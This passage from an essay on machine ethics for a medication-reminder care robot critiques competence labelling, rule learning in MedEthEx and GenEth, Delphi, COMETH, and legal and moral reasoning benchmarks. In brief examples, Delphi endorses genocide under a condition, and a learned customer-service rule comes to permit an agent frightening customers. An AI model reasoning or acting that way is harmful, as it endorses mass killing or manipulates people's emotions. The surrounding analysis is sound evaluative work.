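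A definition by signs can miss what people care about. *The ability to value* describes a severely depressed young person who understands that a treatment could save her life, can reason about the consequences, and refuses it because she has no hope for the future. She may meet all the standard criteria, but her doctor may still reasonably doubt that she can decide. The robot would classify her as competent under this definition. R2 would still send a nurse if missing the dose would do her serious harm, so under R1 to R3 the definition does the most damage with less important drugs, where a refusal could have been an early sign of her depression. The definition also involves a moral choice, because somebody has to decide which signs are enough.

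Another option is to keep the word and give labellers written criteria. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that received only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines. A sentence or two defining `competent` would therefore probably do little to improve agreement.

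Detailed guidelines take a lot of work, and their writers need to know both the subject and the recordings. Röttger and colleagues mention guidelines for Facebook's moderators that ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines have gaps, which labellers fill with their own views, and unconscious bias can persist where the guidelines are clear. The home also has to choose one definition of competence and may overlook minority views in doing so. High agreement then means that labellers apply the chosen definition consistently, but the definition may still be bad. Guidelines also don't remove the difference that Balagopalan and colleagues found, because labellers who apply criteria for a feature are still answering a factual question.

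The home can also send borderline cases to people, as R3 does. A nurse can talk to the resident, and someone is responsible for the decision. But experts disagree about these cases too. *Research involving subjects with Alzheimer’s disease in Italy* notes that doctors may frequently disagree about competence, particularly in mild to moderate dementia. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, compared several assessments of 195 hospital patients. Apart from 38 who were unconscious or severely impaired, a senior psychiatrist judged 14 incapable of consenting. Experienced clinicians identified eight of these 14 (57.1%), and a questionnaire identified five. With so few patients the percentages are rough, and the psychiatrist could have been wrong.

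Sending borderline cases to a nurse also works only if the network flags them. The depressed young person speaks clearly and answers every question, so the network may report `competent` with high confidence, and then no nurse would see the case. A home could have a nurse review a random sample of the confident cases, but this would take more of her time.

The three options can be combined. A clinician could assess each resident's competence in person and enter the dated result in the database, so the network never has to judge it from a short conversation. But competence can change from day to day and differ from one decision to another, so an assessment on Monday about vitamins may not hold on Friday for a heart drug. The network could therefore report observable changes, such as a resident being unable to name a drug she had named the day before. The robot would then call the nurse, who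 would judge whether the resident could still decide for herself.

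## Learning the rules from judged cases

Carers, lawyers and pharmacists had to state their views in general terms to agree on R1 to R3. Many people find it easier to judge one case at a time, so some researchers instead have people enter the facts of each case along with a verdict, and a program learns the rules from these.

### How a program learns a rule

The usual method is inductive logic programming (ILP). The program receives background knowledge, such as the pharmacist's entries, along with positive examples, where a conclusion such as `accept_refusal` should follow, and negative examples, where it should not. It searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, yield the conclusion in every positive example and in no negative one. People narrow the search by listing the predicates that a rule may contain.

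Suppose a care home enters four judged refusals one after another, and each time the program looks for the shortest rule that fits all the cases so far:

| Case | `competent` | `informed` | `repeated_refusal` | `serious_harm` | Verdict | Conditions for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false | accept | `refuses` |
| 2 | false | true | true | false | notify | `refuses, competent` or `refuses, not repeated_refusal` |
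| 3 | true | true | true | false | accept | `refuses, competent` |
| 4 | true | true | false | true | notify | `refuses, competent, not serious_harm` |

After case 1, the program's proposed rule is to accept every refusal. Case 2 is a counterexample, and either of two conditions would fix the rule. Case 3 rules out one of them, because the staff accepted the refusal even though the resident had refused before. The program adds the exception for serious harm after case 4.

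The learned rule is close to R1 but lacks `informed`, because all four residents understood the warning. A robot with this rule would accept a refusal from someone who does not know what the tablet is for.

A wrong verdict can do more damage than a missing case. If a tired nurse had entered "notify" for case 3, the shortest rule to fit all four cases would be

```
accept_refusal :- refuses, not repeated_refusal, not serious_harm.
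```

Competence has dropped out altogether. At least anybody who reads the rule can see that it is missing.

### MedEthEx

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, used inductive logic programming (ILP) to build MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on one type of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a healthcare professional has recommended, the professional must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

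Three duties are at stake, and each action gets a value for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction:

- **Nonmaleficence** (avoiding harm): if the treatment would prevent severe harm, trying again scores +2 and accepting scores −2. For lesser harm the values are +1 and −1, and if there is no harm to prevent, both are 0.
- **Beneficence** (doing good): the values work the same way, but for improvements in the patient's quality of life.
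- **Respect for autonomy:** trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

A fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding and freedom from both outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fears. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The last three columns of the table give the value for the right action minus the value for the other action.

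| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
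| Simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast and probably depressed | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case produced four negative examples. From these eight examples, the program learned when one action is preferable to another. Leaving out the conditions that are always true, its principle is

```
prefer action 1 to action 2 if
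      autonomy ≥ 3
   or nonmaleficence ≥ −1 and beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
   or nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
   or beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2
```

where each number is a difference between the two actions. In words, the professional should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to some harm or cost him a large improvement in his quality of life. Otherwise the professional should accept. This is a sensible principle, and nobody had written it down for the program.

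The principle also covers the 14 cases that were not used to train the program. Anderson and colleagues stress this result, but it is less impressive than it sounds because 12 of those cases follow from the training cases. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do less harm, and this settles eight cases. Four more follow in the same way from the other training cases. The program had to go beyond this kind of inference only in the two cases where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm but not otherwise improve the patient's life. The project's own ethicist and a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock supplied the right answers, so nobody independent had checked them.

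#### Why weights do not fit these cases

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe MedEthEx as a program that adds up weighted duties. Anderson and colleagues say the opposite: they chose ILP because weights cannot express how the duties relate to each other. Two of the training cases are enough to show this. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic is right only if

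3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, so *n* + *b* < ¾*a*

Trying again with the cancer patient is right only if

2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *n* + *b* > *a*

No positive weights satisfy both. Autonomy would have to weigh more for a patient who knows what he is doing than for one who doesn't. The learned principle allows for this with a separate clause for fully autonomous refusals.

The clauses also address a criticism of this line of work in Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They imagine a company that sends an unjustly accused manager to prison to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. This is a good objection to a weighted sum, but a clause that sets a lower limit on autonomy can forbid the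 violation however many people gain.

### GenEth

For MedEthEx, the researchers chose the duties and the scale in advance. GenEth, a later program by two of them, starts with neither and builds both through dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* presents a dialogue about whether a system that reminds patients to take their medicine should notify an overseer when a patient won't take it, a dilemma very similar to the refused dose.

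1. Missing the dose would harm the patient, and the ethicist judges that the system should notify. She enters "harm" as the relevant feature, and GenEth infers a duty to minimize it.
2. The dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable. The ethicist judges that the system should not notify. But the benefit counts in favour of notifying, so nothing she has entered supports her verdict. GenEth prompts her for another feature, and she adds respect for autonomy.
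3. The dose would remove debilitating symptoms, and the verdict is to notify. The features and their values are the same as in case 2, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2.
4. The dose would bring a small benefit, and the patient doesn't respond at all. The verdict is to notify, which again contradicts case 2. The ethicist adds a fourth feature, interaction.

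The final principle is to notify if missing the dose would harm the patient or deprive her of a considerable benefit, or if she doesn't respond. Otherwise the system leaves her alone. R2 is less strict, since it requires serious harm. The learned principle has no counterpart to R3. None of the four cases involved a confused or uninformed patient, so nothing in them triggered a prompt for competence in GenEth.

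#### Regions of preference

Like MedEthEx, GenEth compares two actions by subtracting their values for each duty. With one duty, on a scale from −1 to +1, the difference is +2 if the preferable action satisfies the duty and the other violates it. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example with a difference of −2. GenEth starts from the rule "difference ≥ −2", which covers both examples, and raises the limit to −1 to exclude the negative one. Under this rule, an action still counts as preferable to another with the same value, because 0 is above −1. Once someone enters such a tie as a negative example, GenEth raises the limit to 1.

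With several duties, each pair of actions is a point in a space with one axis per duty. Each clause of the principle defines a box in this space, with a lower limit on some axes and no upper limit. GenEth ranks the first action above the second if their point lies in any box. It raises the lower limits of one box until the box contains no negative examples. If that excludes a positive example, GenEth adds another box for it. The boxes are much larger than the few points that produced them, so the principle also covers new cases.

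Sometimes the learned rules are too broad. Anderson and Anderson (2014) trained their program, *GenEth*, on six cases about when an automated car should take control from its driver. One clause of the resulting principle prefers whichever action better keeps the car in its lane, and another prefers whichever better prevents imminent harm to people. Neither clause has any further condition. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and taking control would bring the car back into it. The car should take control under the lane clause but not under the harm clause, so the principle prefers each action to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding this case would refine it, but only if an ethicist thought of the case first.

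#### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles on 28 multiple-choice questions from four fields: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, matched the program's. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28. Refused treatment, the subject of MedEthEx, drew the most disagreement.

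These figures overstate the program's performance. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he or she agreed with all 28 answers. The other four agreed with 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, for which GenEth reproduces the verdict that somebody entered, so those questions measured whether other ethicists shared that verdict. Only about 11 questions tested the program on new cases, and the overall figure doesn't separate them from the rest. With two actions to choose between, random answers would have matched the ethicists' about half the time.

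### A customer-service agent

Company codes of conduct have the same gap between principle and action as "respect her autonomy". Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, quote a company's promise that all correspondence will be easy to understand, professional and accurate. They write the clear parts of such a code by hand in answer set programming and learn the missing rules from judged conversations. One hand-written rule is that an incorrect answer is unethical.

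In their other paper from the same year, a trainer enters a customer's question, the agent's answer, the relevant facts and a verdict. After each case, a program called ILED revises the rules if necessary:

| The agent's answer | Facts entered | Verdict | An answer is unethical if … |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is a healthy way to lose weight | no supporting evidence | unethical | (always) |
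| Another claim | supporting evidence | not unethical | it lacks supporting evidence |
| Without our product, you become fat | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | (no change) |
| Another claim | exploits emotions, spreads no false belief | not unethical | it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

The program learned something from the fourth case that the researchers probably didn't intend. They write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by deliberately making them afraid or sad. But the trainer accepted an answer that exploits emotions, and that single verdict was enough to make the rules allow the agent to frighten customers, as long as it has evidence and spreads no false belief.

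Dyoub and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and their set of examples small. The table of their run lists six cases, and they report no test on new ones. The example in their other paper has five cases. From these, the program learned in less than two seconds that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan, such as "environmentally friendly", that is irrelevant to the customer's question. But all three unethical answers met both conditions and the two acceptable answers met neither, so it is impossible to tell from these examples whether both conditions matter.

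Two years later, *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) described a working prototype that monitors a customer-service chat and alerts the agent to unethical answers. If no rule applies, a human expert labels the case, and the system learns a new rule from it. The researchers had again tested it only on "a very small set of examples" and had set up a website to collect more. So far, these experiments show that the method runs, but they provide little evidence of how good its rules would be after a thousand conversations.

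### The objection from ethicists' intuitions

Every program of this kind needs someone to supply the verdicts. Anderson and Anderson use verdicts on which ethicists agree, following Ross, who regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science. Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument, and that irrelevant details of a situation can change people's intuitions. A principle that fits all the verdicts will also reproduce any prejudice in them.

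Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons' reply that there is "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters", but they doubt it. Their evidence is indirect because, as they admit in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson later cited more relevant studies, which found the same biases in professional ethicists as in other people.

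The Andersons also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions that ethicists disagree about, and that ethicists are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine can't always avoid a decision, since doing nothing is also a choice. For example, if ethicists disagree about whether the care robot should report a refusal, the robot can't stay neutral by leaving the matter to the nurse, because telling her about the refusal is one of the two options in dispute.

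GenEth could in principle do more than copy intuitions. When two verdicts contradict each other, it prompts the ethicist to change one or find a relevant difference between the cases. If she can't find a difference, she may realize that one of her verdicts was a prejudice. This is an advantage over a program that averages people's judgements. But in the dialogue about medication, the ethicist never changed a verdict. She added a feature or widened a scale each time. A determined person could always do this and make almost any set of verdicts consistent. If the staff who called the nurse more readily about residents with a foreign accent entered "accent" as a feature, GenEth would learn a rule about accents. As with biased precedents, others could at least read the rule and reject it.

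I think the objection succeeds if the aim is to discover what is right, because agreement among ethicists shows only that they share an intuition. But a care home may only want rules that match the considered judgements of people it trusts, in which case the program should reproduce those judgements.

### Learned rules and a network that supplies facts

MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases, whereas a network that recognizes refusals may need thousands of labelled recordings. ILP needs so few cases because people have already reduced each one to a handful of numbers or predicates. The result is a few lines that a nurse can read, and each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it. But none of these programs could work out what a resident meant from video of her pushing a cup away.

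People had to supply the information from which these programs calculated duty values. MedEthEx derives them from a user's answers to a series of questions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that used a learned principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to notify the overseer. The overseer had to enter when the medicine was due, how much harm could result from missing it, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and similar figures for the benefit. The robot used these to calculate how the duty values changed over time, so it could respond as hours passed but not when a patient suddenly looked ill.

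The customer-service prototype accepts text through a translator that handles simple sentences. The translator turns "ProductX is environmentally friendly" into a predicate, but someone must already have recorded that this is a sensitive slogan. Unless someone has also entered that the slogan is relevant, the program treats it as irrelevant and the answer as unethical.

Much of the moral judgement is also made in choosing these inputs. The man with the growth on his face gets another talk with his doctor because the doctor suspects depression and enters +1 for autonomy under accepting his refusal. If the doctor had entered +2, the recommendation under the principle would have been to accept it. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure duties on a scale from −2 to +2, and prefer to learn from facts about the case. Their facts are easier to read than the numbers, but "exploits emotions"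 is no more clear-cut than "competent", because someone still has to decide what counts as exploitation.

A hybrid system could use both kinds of learning, with a network to identify the facts and ILP to generate rules for people to approve. But if ILP learned from facts that the network had identified, the network's mistakes could become rules. Suppose the network misclassified a polite nod as understanding, and a nurse who knew better entered "notify". The program would then have a case in which a competent, informed resident refused a vitamin and the right action was to notify. It would have to fit this case, perhaps by adding a condition about repeated refusals or the time of day. The home should therefore have a person check the facts of every training case and use the network to supply facts only once the rules are settled.

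## Accuracy of rules, learned judgements and combinations of the two

An end-to-end model has no rule base to check, so developers test it by comparing its verdicts with people's. The philosopher Marcello Guarini did this on a tiny scale in 2006. He trained a neural network on 22 cases in which somebody killed a person or let one die, to see whether it could then classify other cases without being given any principles. His experiment was part of the debate about moral particularism, and 22 cases are far too few to show how well such a network would work in practice.

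Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI later trained Delphi on a much larger scale, using about 1.7 million human moral judgements about everyday situations. When people checked the first version's answers to new questions in 2021, they accepted about 92%, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 with no special training on these judgements. But the test questions came from the same collections as the training data, and the public soon typed in other kinds. When someone asked about committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy", Delphi's answer was that you should. A written prohibition on killing would have prevented this answer, whatever the condition.

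In the 2025 journal version, the developers say that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States and that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also combined it with explicit top-down rules, an approach they trace to Rawls. They consider such hybrids promising for more reliable moral reasoning and present their own as a demonstration for others to build on.

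### Grouping judgements by context

COMETH, the system presented in *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), uses readable facts as an intermediate step between the description of an action and the verdict. It learns from 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of action, such as euthanasia or stealing. The 101 participants, mostly Spanish and French, each judged 50 scenarios, marking the action as deserving blame, deserving support or neutral, so only about 17 people judged each scenario. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him, which matches 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17.

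COMETH works in four steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, and a clustering program groups scenarios with similar actions.
2. Within each action, another program groups scenarios that people judged in similar ways. Morlat and colleagues call these groups contexts.
3. The language model lists five short descriptive features for each context, such as "late at night", and marks which of them are present in each scenario.
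4. A statistical model learns a weight for each feature. It uses the features to assign a new scenario to a context, and predicts the most common verdict in that context.

For the second step, the program measures how far the judgements of a scenario are from those of an existing context:

distance = Σ p(r) × log( p(r) / q(r) )

Here p(r) is the share of people who gave verdict r on the scenario, and q(r) is the share in the context. The closest context to the farmer's case has 8% blame, 33% neutral and 59% support. The distance is about 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.12, so the program adds the scenario to that context. If every distance had been above the threshold, the program would have started a new context.

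Morlat and colleagues compared the predictions of COMETH, and of language models that answered directly, with the majority verdict on each scenario. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Next-80B, a 2025 model, averaged over the prompts they tried.

| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
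| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

Qwen alone agreed with the majority on 44% to 46% of scenarios, depending on the prompt, and COMETH agreed on 55% to 63% across three language models. Morlat and colleagues claim a larger gain in their abstract, from about 30% to about 60%. The 30% seems to be an average over all three models that counts every answer in the wrong format as a disagreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about euthanasia under one prompt, although the detailed results list its agreement there as 100%. Qwen is the only baseline unaffected by this problem, because it always answered in the right format, and the gain over Qwen is about 15 percentage points.

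Even that comparison favours COMETH, because it learned from the participants' verdicts on other scenarios with the same action, while Qwen was given none of their verdicts. Giving Qwen the same examples would have been fairer. The language model also selected its features using all 50 scenarios for an action, apparently including those later held out for the test. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so COMETH was no better than chance at predicting judgements about lies.

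Most of the system's errors arise when it works out the context. If it always placed a scenario in the right context, its verdict would match the majority about 90% of the time. But the features it relies on are often wrong. In one published example, a father steals food to feed his starving children. The language model marked eight features as present, but only two of them, "food for family" and "urgent need", are in the sentence. The other six were a disaster, neighbours, warehouses, fruit from a stall, snacks from a cafeteria and winter essentials. Morlat and colleagues nevertheless consider the marks consistent with what a person would enter. The farmer's scenario has the feature "armed attacker", although nothing in the sentence suggests that the stranger had a weapon.

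They also tried features they had assigned by hand when writing the scenarios. Agreement rose to 90% for euthanasia and 94% for protest but dropped to 44% for killing to protect, and the average was again 59%. Better facts therefore don't guarantee better agreement, and a system can predict people's verdicts fairly well from partly invented facts.

For the refused dose, one score therefore can't measure everything the care home needs to know. The learned component may misjudge whether the resident understood the warning, the inference engine may misapply R1 to the input it receives, and people may disagree with the verdict even if the facts are right and the engine applies R1 correctly. The tests of Delphi and COMETH measure only whether people agree with the verdicts.

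### Translating law into programs

Law is a better field for testing rule application, because a statute usually determines the right answer and no survey is needed. *DeonticBench* contains 6,232 questions about applying rules, divided into five sets. In one set, a model calculates a person's US federal income tax. In another, it judges claims about tax, such as that Alice's exemption for 2015 is $4,000. The other three cover airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each question includes the relevant rules and the facts of the case. The benchmark's developers, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, tested models that other organizations had built.

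In the free-form setting, the models reasoned in English and stated an answer. In the Prolog setting, they translated the rules and the facts into a program, which a Prolog engine ran. Some of the Prolog prompts included worked examples. The table shows how GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, did on the hardest questions in each set.

| Question | Free-form | Prolog, no examples | Prolog with examples |
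|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fee | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Claim about tax | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeal | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The top two rows show the percentage of amounts that were correct. The other three rows have only two possible answers and show macro-F1, which gives both answers equal weight. On a balanced set, flipping a coin would score about 50.

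Prolog helped GPT-5.1 with amounts and housing law but hurt it on claims about tax. For immigration appeals, the differences are well within the margin of error, since there are only 28 hard cases. Other models had different patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, scored 70.0 on tax claims in the free-form setting but 28.7 in Prolog with examples. Worked examples raised GPT-5.2's score on baggage fees from 2.5% to 77.9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 18.5% to 90.8%, but they lowered o3's score on tax amounts from 44.4% to 15.2%.

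All these scores are lower than they would be in normal use, because the questions were selected for difficulty. Three models first wrote two Prolog programs each for every question, and a question counted as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. People then removed the unclear questions. Scores below 50 on two-way questions are less surprising given that similar models had already failed on them. This selection also puts the Prolog setting at a disadvantage, because it collects questions on which Prolog had failed and leaves out those on which only free-form reasoning would have failed. An earlier step favoured Prolog, because the group discarded any question for which o3 couldn't write a correct reference program in two attempts. Every remaining question can therefore be solved in Prolog.

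The group also examined the Prolog programs for questions that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every time. In housing law, the programs used the wrong rule in 94% to 97% of cases, depending on the prompt. For tax amounts, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status (42% to 52%), even though the case descriptions average only about 80 tokens, or a few sentences. For baggage fees, the models mostly had the right rules and facts but made mistakes with arithmetic or thresholds.

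A care robot would avoid the first kind of error, because people have already chosen its rules and translated them into logic. An engine would also avoid the arithmetic mistakes if people had written the formulas, but wrong facts would remain.

How a system fails matters as well as how often it fails. In the Prolog setting, models more often produced something unusable, such as a program that didn't run, while in the free-form setting they more often gave a wrong answer. The scoring treats both as errors, but a robot could call a nurse when a program doesn't run. It would have no reason to call one after a wrong answer that looks like any other.

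### Exceptions to exceptions

Policies are often harder to apply when their exceptions have exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared language models with a rule engine on 225 cases with such rules. All three work for Aethis, which makes the engine, so the comparison is not independent. They have published the cases and the test program, which lets others repeat the comparison.

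One of their rule sets is an invented law about spacecraft crews. A pilot must have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. In logic, a pilot meets the requirement if

(hours ≥ 500 ∧ licence) ∨ (age ≥ 60 ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ hours ≥ 1000

A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs. They seem to have treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

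The table shows the share of cases each model got right. The rules on English-language requirements come from British citizenship law and give several ways to meet the requirements, but have no deeply nested exceptions. The insurance rules, modelled on policies for large building projects, have five successive levels of exception. The April test of the insurance rules included 16 additional cases. A dash means that Simpson and colleagues did not run the test or report a result.

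| Model | English, March 2026 | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | – | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 89.7% | 98.5% | – | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.2% | 88.2% | – | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 75.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | – | 79.3% | 87.8% |

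In the March results, nested exceptions clearly lowered the accuracy of most models. Simpson and colleagues call this "exception chain collapse". The effect was weaker in April. Depth can't be the only cause, because in April Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the insurance rules than on the spacecraft law, which has fewer levels of exceptions.

In March, Opus 4.6 failed on seven spacecraft cases. When Simpson and colleagues ran each of these ten more times, it got none of the 70 runs right, so taking a majority vote among repeated answers would not have helped. They then tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections dropped from seven to four, but the prompt made the model apply exemptions too readily. It wrongly approved 20 people, including one with 499 hours, and its accuracy fell to 64.7%. They tested only one such prompt in detail, so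 a better one may exist.

By April, Opus 4.6 failed only one spacecraft case, although its name and the prompt were the same. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the model had changed without notice. This is plausible for Opus, because it had failed so consistently before. The change in GPT-5.4's insurance score is weaker evidence because it involves only two cases. An unannounced improvement would be almost as inconvenient for a care home as a decline, since nobody could rely on last month's test.

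They also wrote 20 harder insurance cases to test whether the strongest models would still fail. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at its low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. Three of these four setups failed on the same case, this time by approving a claim that the policy excluded.

Simpson and colleagues first reported that GPT-5.3 got 27% of a small set of nested cases right, but raised the figure to 64% after finding that their test program had cut off some of the model's answers. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did badly at low reasoning effort, because they could not reproduce it.

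#### What the engine's perfect score means

The engine got all 225 cases right, and all of the later ones. But the correct answers to the 225 cases are whatever follows from the rules that people had written for the engine, and it received the facts as completed fields, such as `hours = 1000`. A perfect score therefore shows that the software evaluates its formulas correctly, but not whether those formulas match the law. Simpson and colleagues say they guarantee the execution of a rule and leave its wording to tests and expert review. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship rules and cases, but the lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist has checked them.

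R1 to R3 are much shallower than the spacecraft law. They contain a single override, and a current language model would probably apply them without error if it received the five facts as true or false. So accuracy alone is a weak argument for using an engine in the care robot. The stronger arguments are that the engine won't change between March and April and that a nurse can follow each step. Accuracy would matter more once the home added exceptions for fasting, for residents who have recently changed drugs, and for nights when the nurse is alone.

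### A language model that supplies facts to an engine

Another test in *Confidently Wrong* comes closer to the hybrid design. Simpson and colleagues took nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions compiled by other researchers. For each task, a language model drafted rules from the official description, and the drafts had to pass a few test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each new case and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rules. In this test the engine could fail, because it depended on a learned component and on rules that were not correct by definition.

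| Tasks | Cases | Sonnet 4.6 with engine | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 949 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Hearsay and loan clauses | 74 | 97.3% | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Six randomly chosen tasks | 850 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |

The remaining 25 cases, about whether a court has jurisdiction over somebody, made no difference between Sonnet with and without the engine.

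Two tasks account for 21 of the 29 additional correct answers. One is to decide whether evidence is hearsay, which it is only if it is a statement, somebody made it outside court, and a party is using it to prove that its content is true. The other is to find out whether a loan agreement contains a certain protection for lenders that also has several parts. Simpson and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected language models to struggle with them. The engine raised accuracy by one percentage point on the six tasks they drew at random, most of which only require recognizing what a clause or question is about.

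A rule engine can help only if there is more than one judgement to combine. If the only question is whether a contract clause limits damages, the learned component has to answer it, and the engine passes the answer on.

GPT-5.4 alone got only 62.7% of the 949 cases right. Simpson and colleagues attribute most of this to the standard LegalBench prompt, which suited that model badly, and advise against treating the figure as a measure of its ability. The hybrid system's rule writers could refine their hints on a separate half of the cases, and they added expert guidance for some tasks, while the models alone received the standard prompts. This extra help may explain part of the hybrid system's three-point lead over Sonnet.

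The hybrid still got 49 cases wrong. Since the engine evaluates its formulas exactly, each error must come from a misread fact, a faulty rule or a disputable official answer. In the care home, errors in separate facts would still accumulate, however reliable the engine is.

### What current models do well on moral questions

The legal results might suggest that language models reason badly, and some researchers have concluded that they reason badly about morality too. One of the main pieces of evidence is MoReBench, a 2025 collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should contain. Even the best language models missed many of these points when they analysed the dilemmas in their own words.

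Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers had to list everything that mattered, while the models had to write an analysis, which sensibly leaves some things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had the models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' checklists each one covered.

| Model | Its own checklist | Its free analysis |
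|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

So these models can name most of the considerations a philosopher would. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human checklists broke MoReBench's own requirement that points be general. When they rewrote the checklists, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

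Oddly, though, Llama 3.1 8B's checklists covered more than Gemini's did, although it is a small model from 2024 and its free analyses were much worse than the other models'. Either even small models can identify what matters in a dilemma, as Zhu and Lazar think, or a checklist can score well with general points such as "considers everyone affected", or both. Either way, the checklist score doesn't show whether a model is a good moral reasoner or a mediocre one.

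Zhu and Lazar also compared the points that only one side had listed, using 100 dilemmas and 11 models. The models had 2.26 times as many of these points as the philosophers. A point counted only if both a text-similarity measure and a language model, GPT-5.4, classified it as unique to one side. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 11 models tested, and its own checklists had by far the highest ratio, 4.44, so a human judge would have been more convincing.

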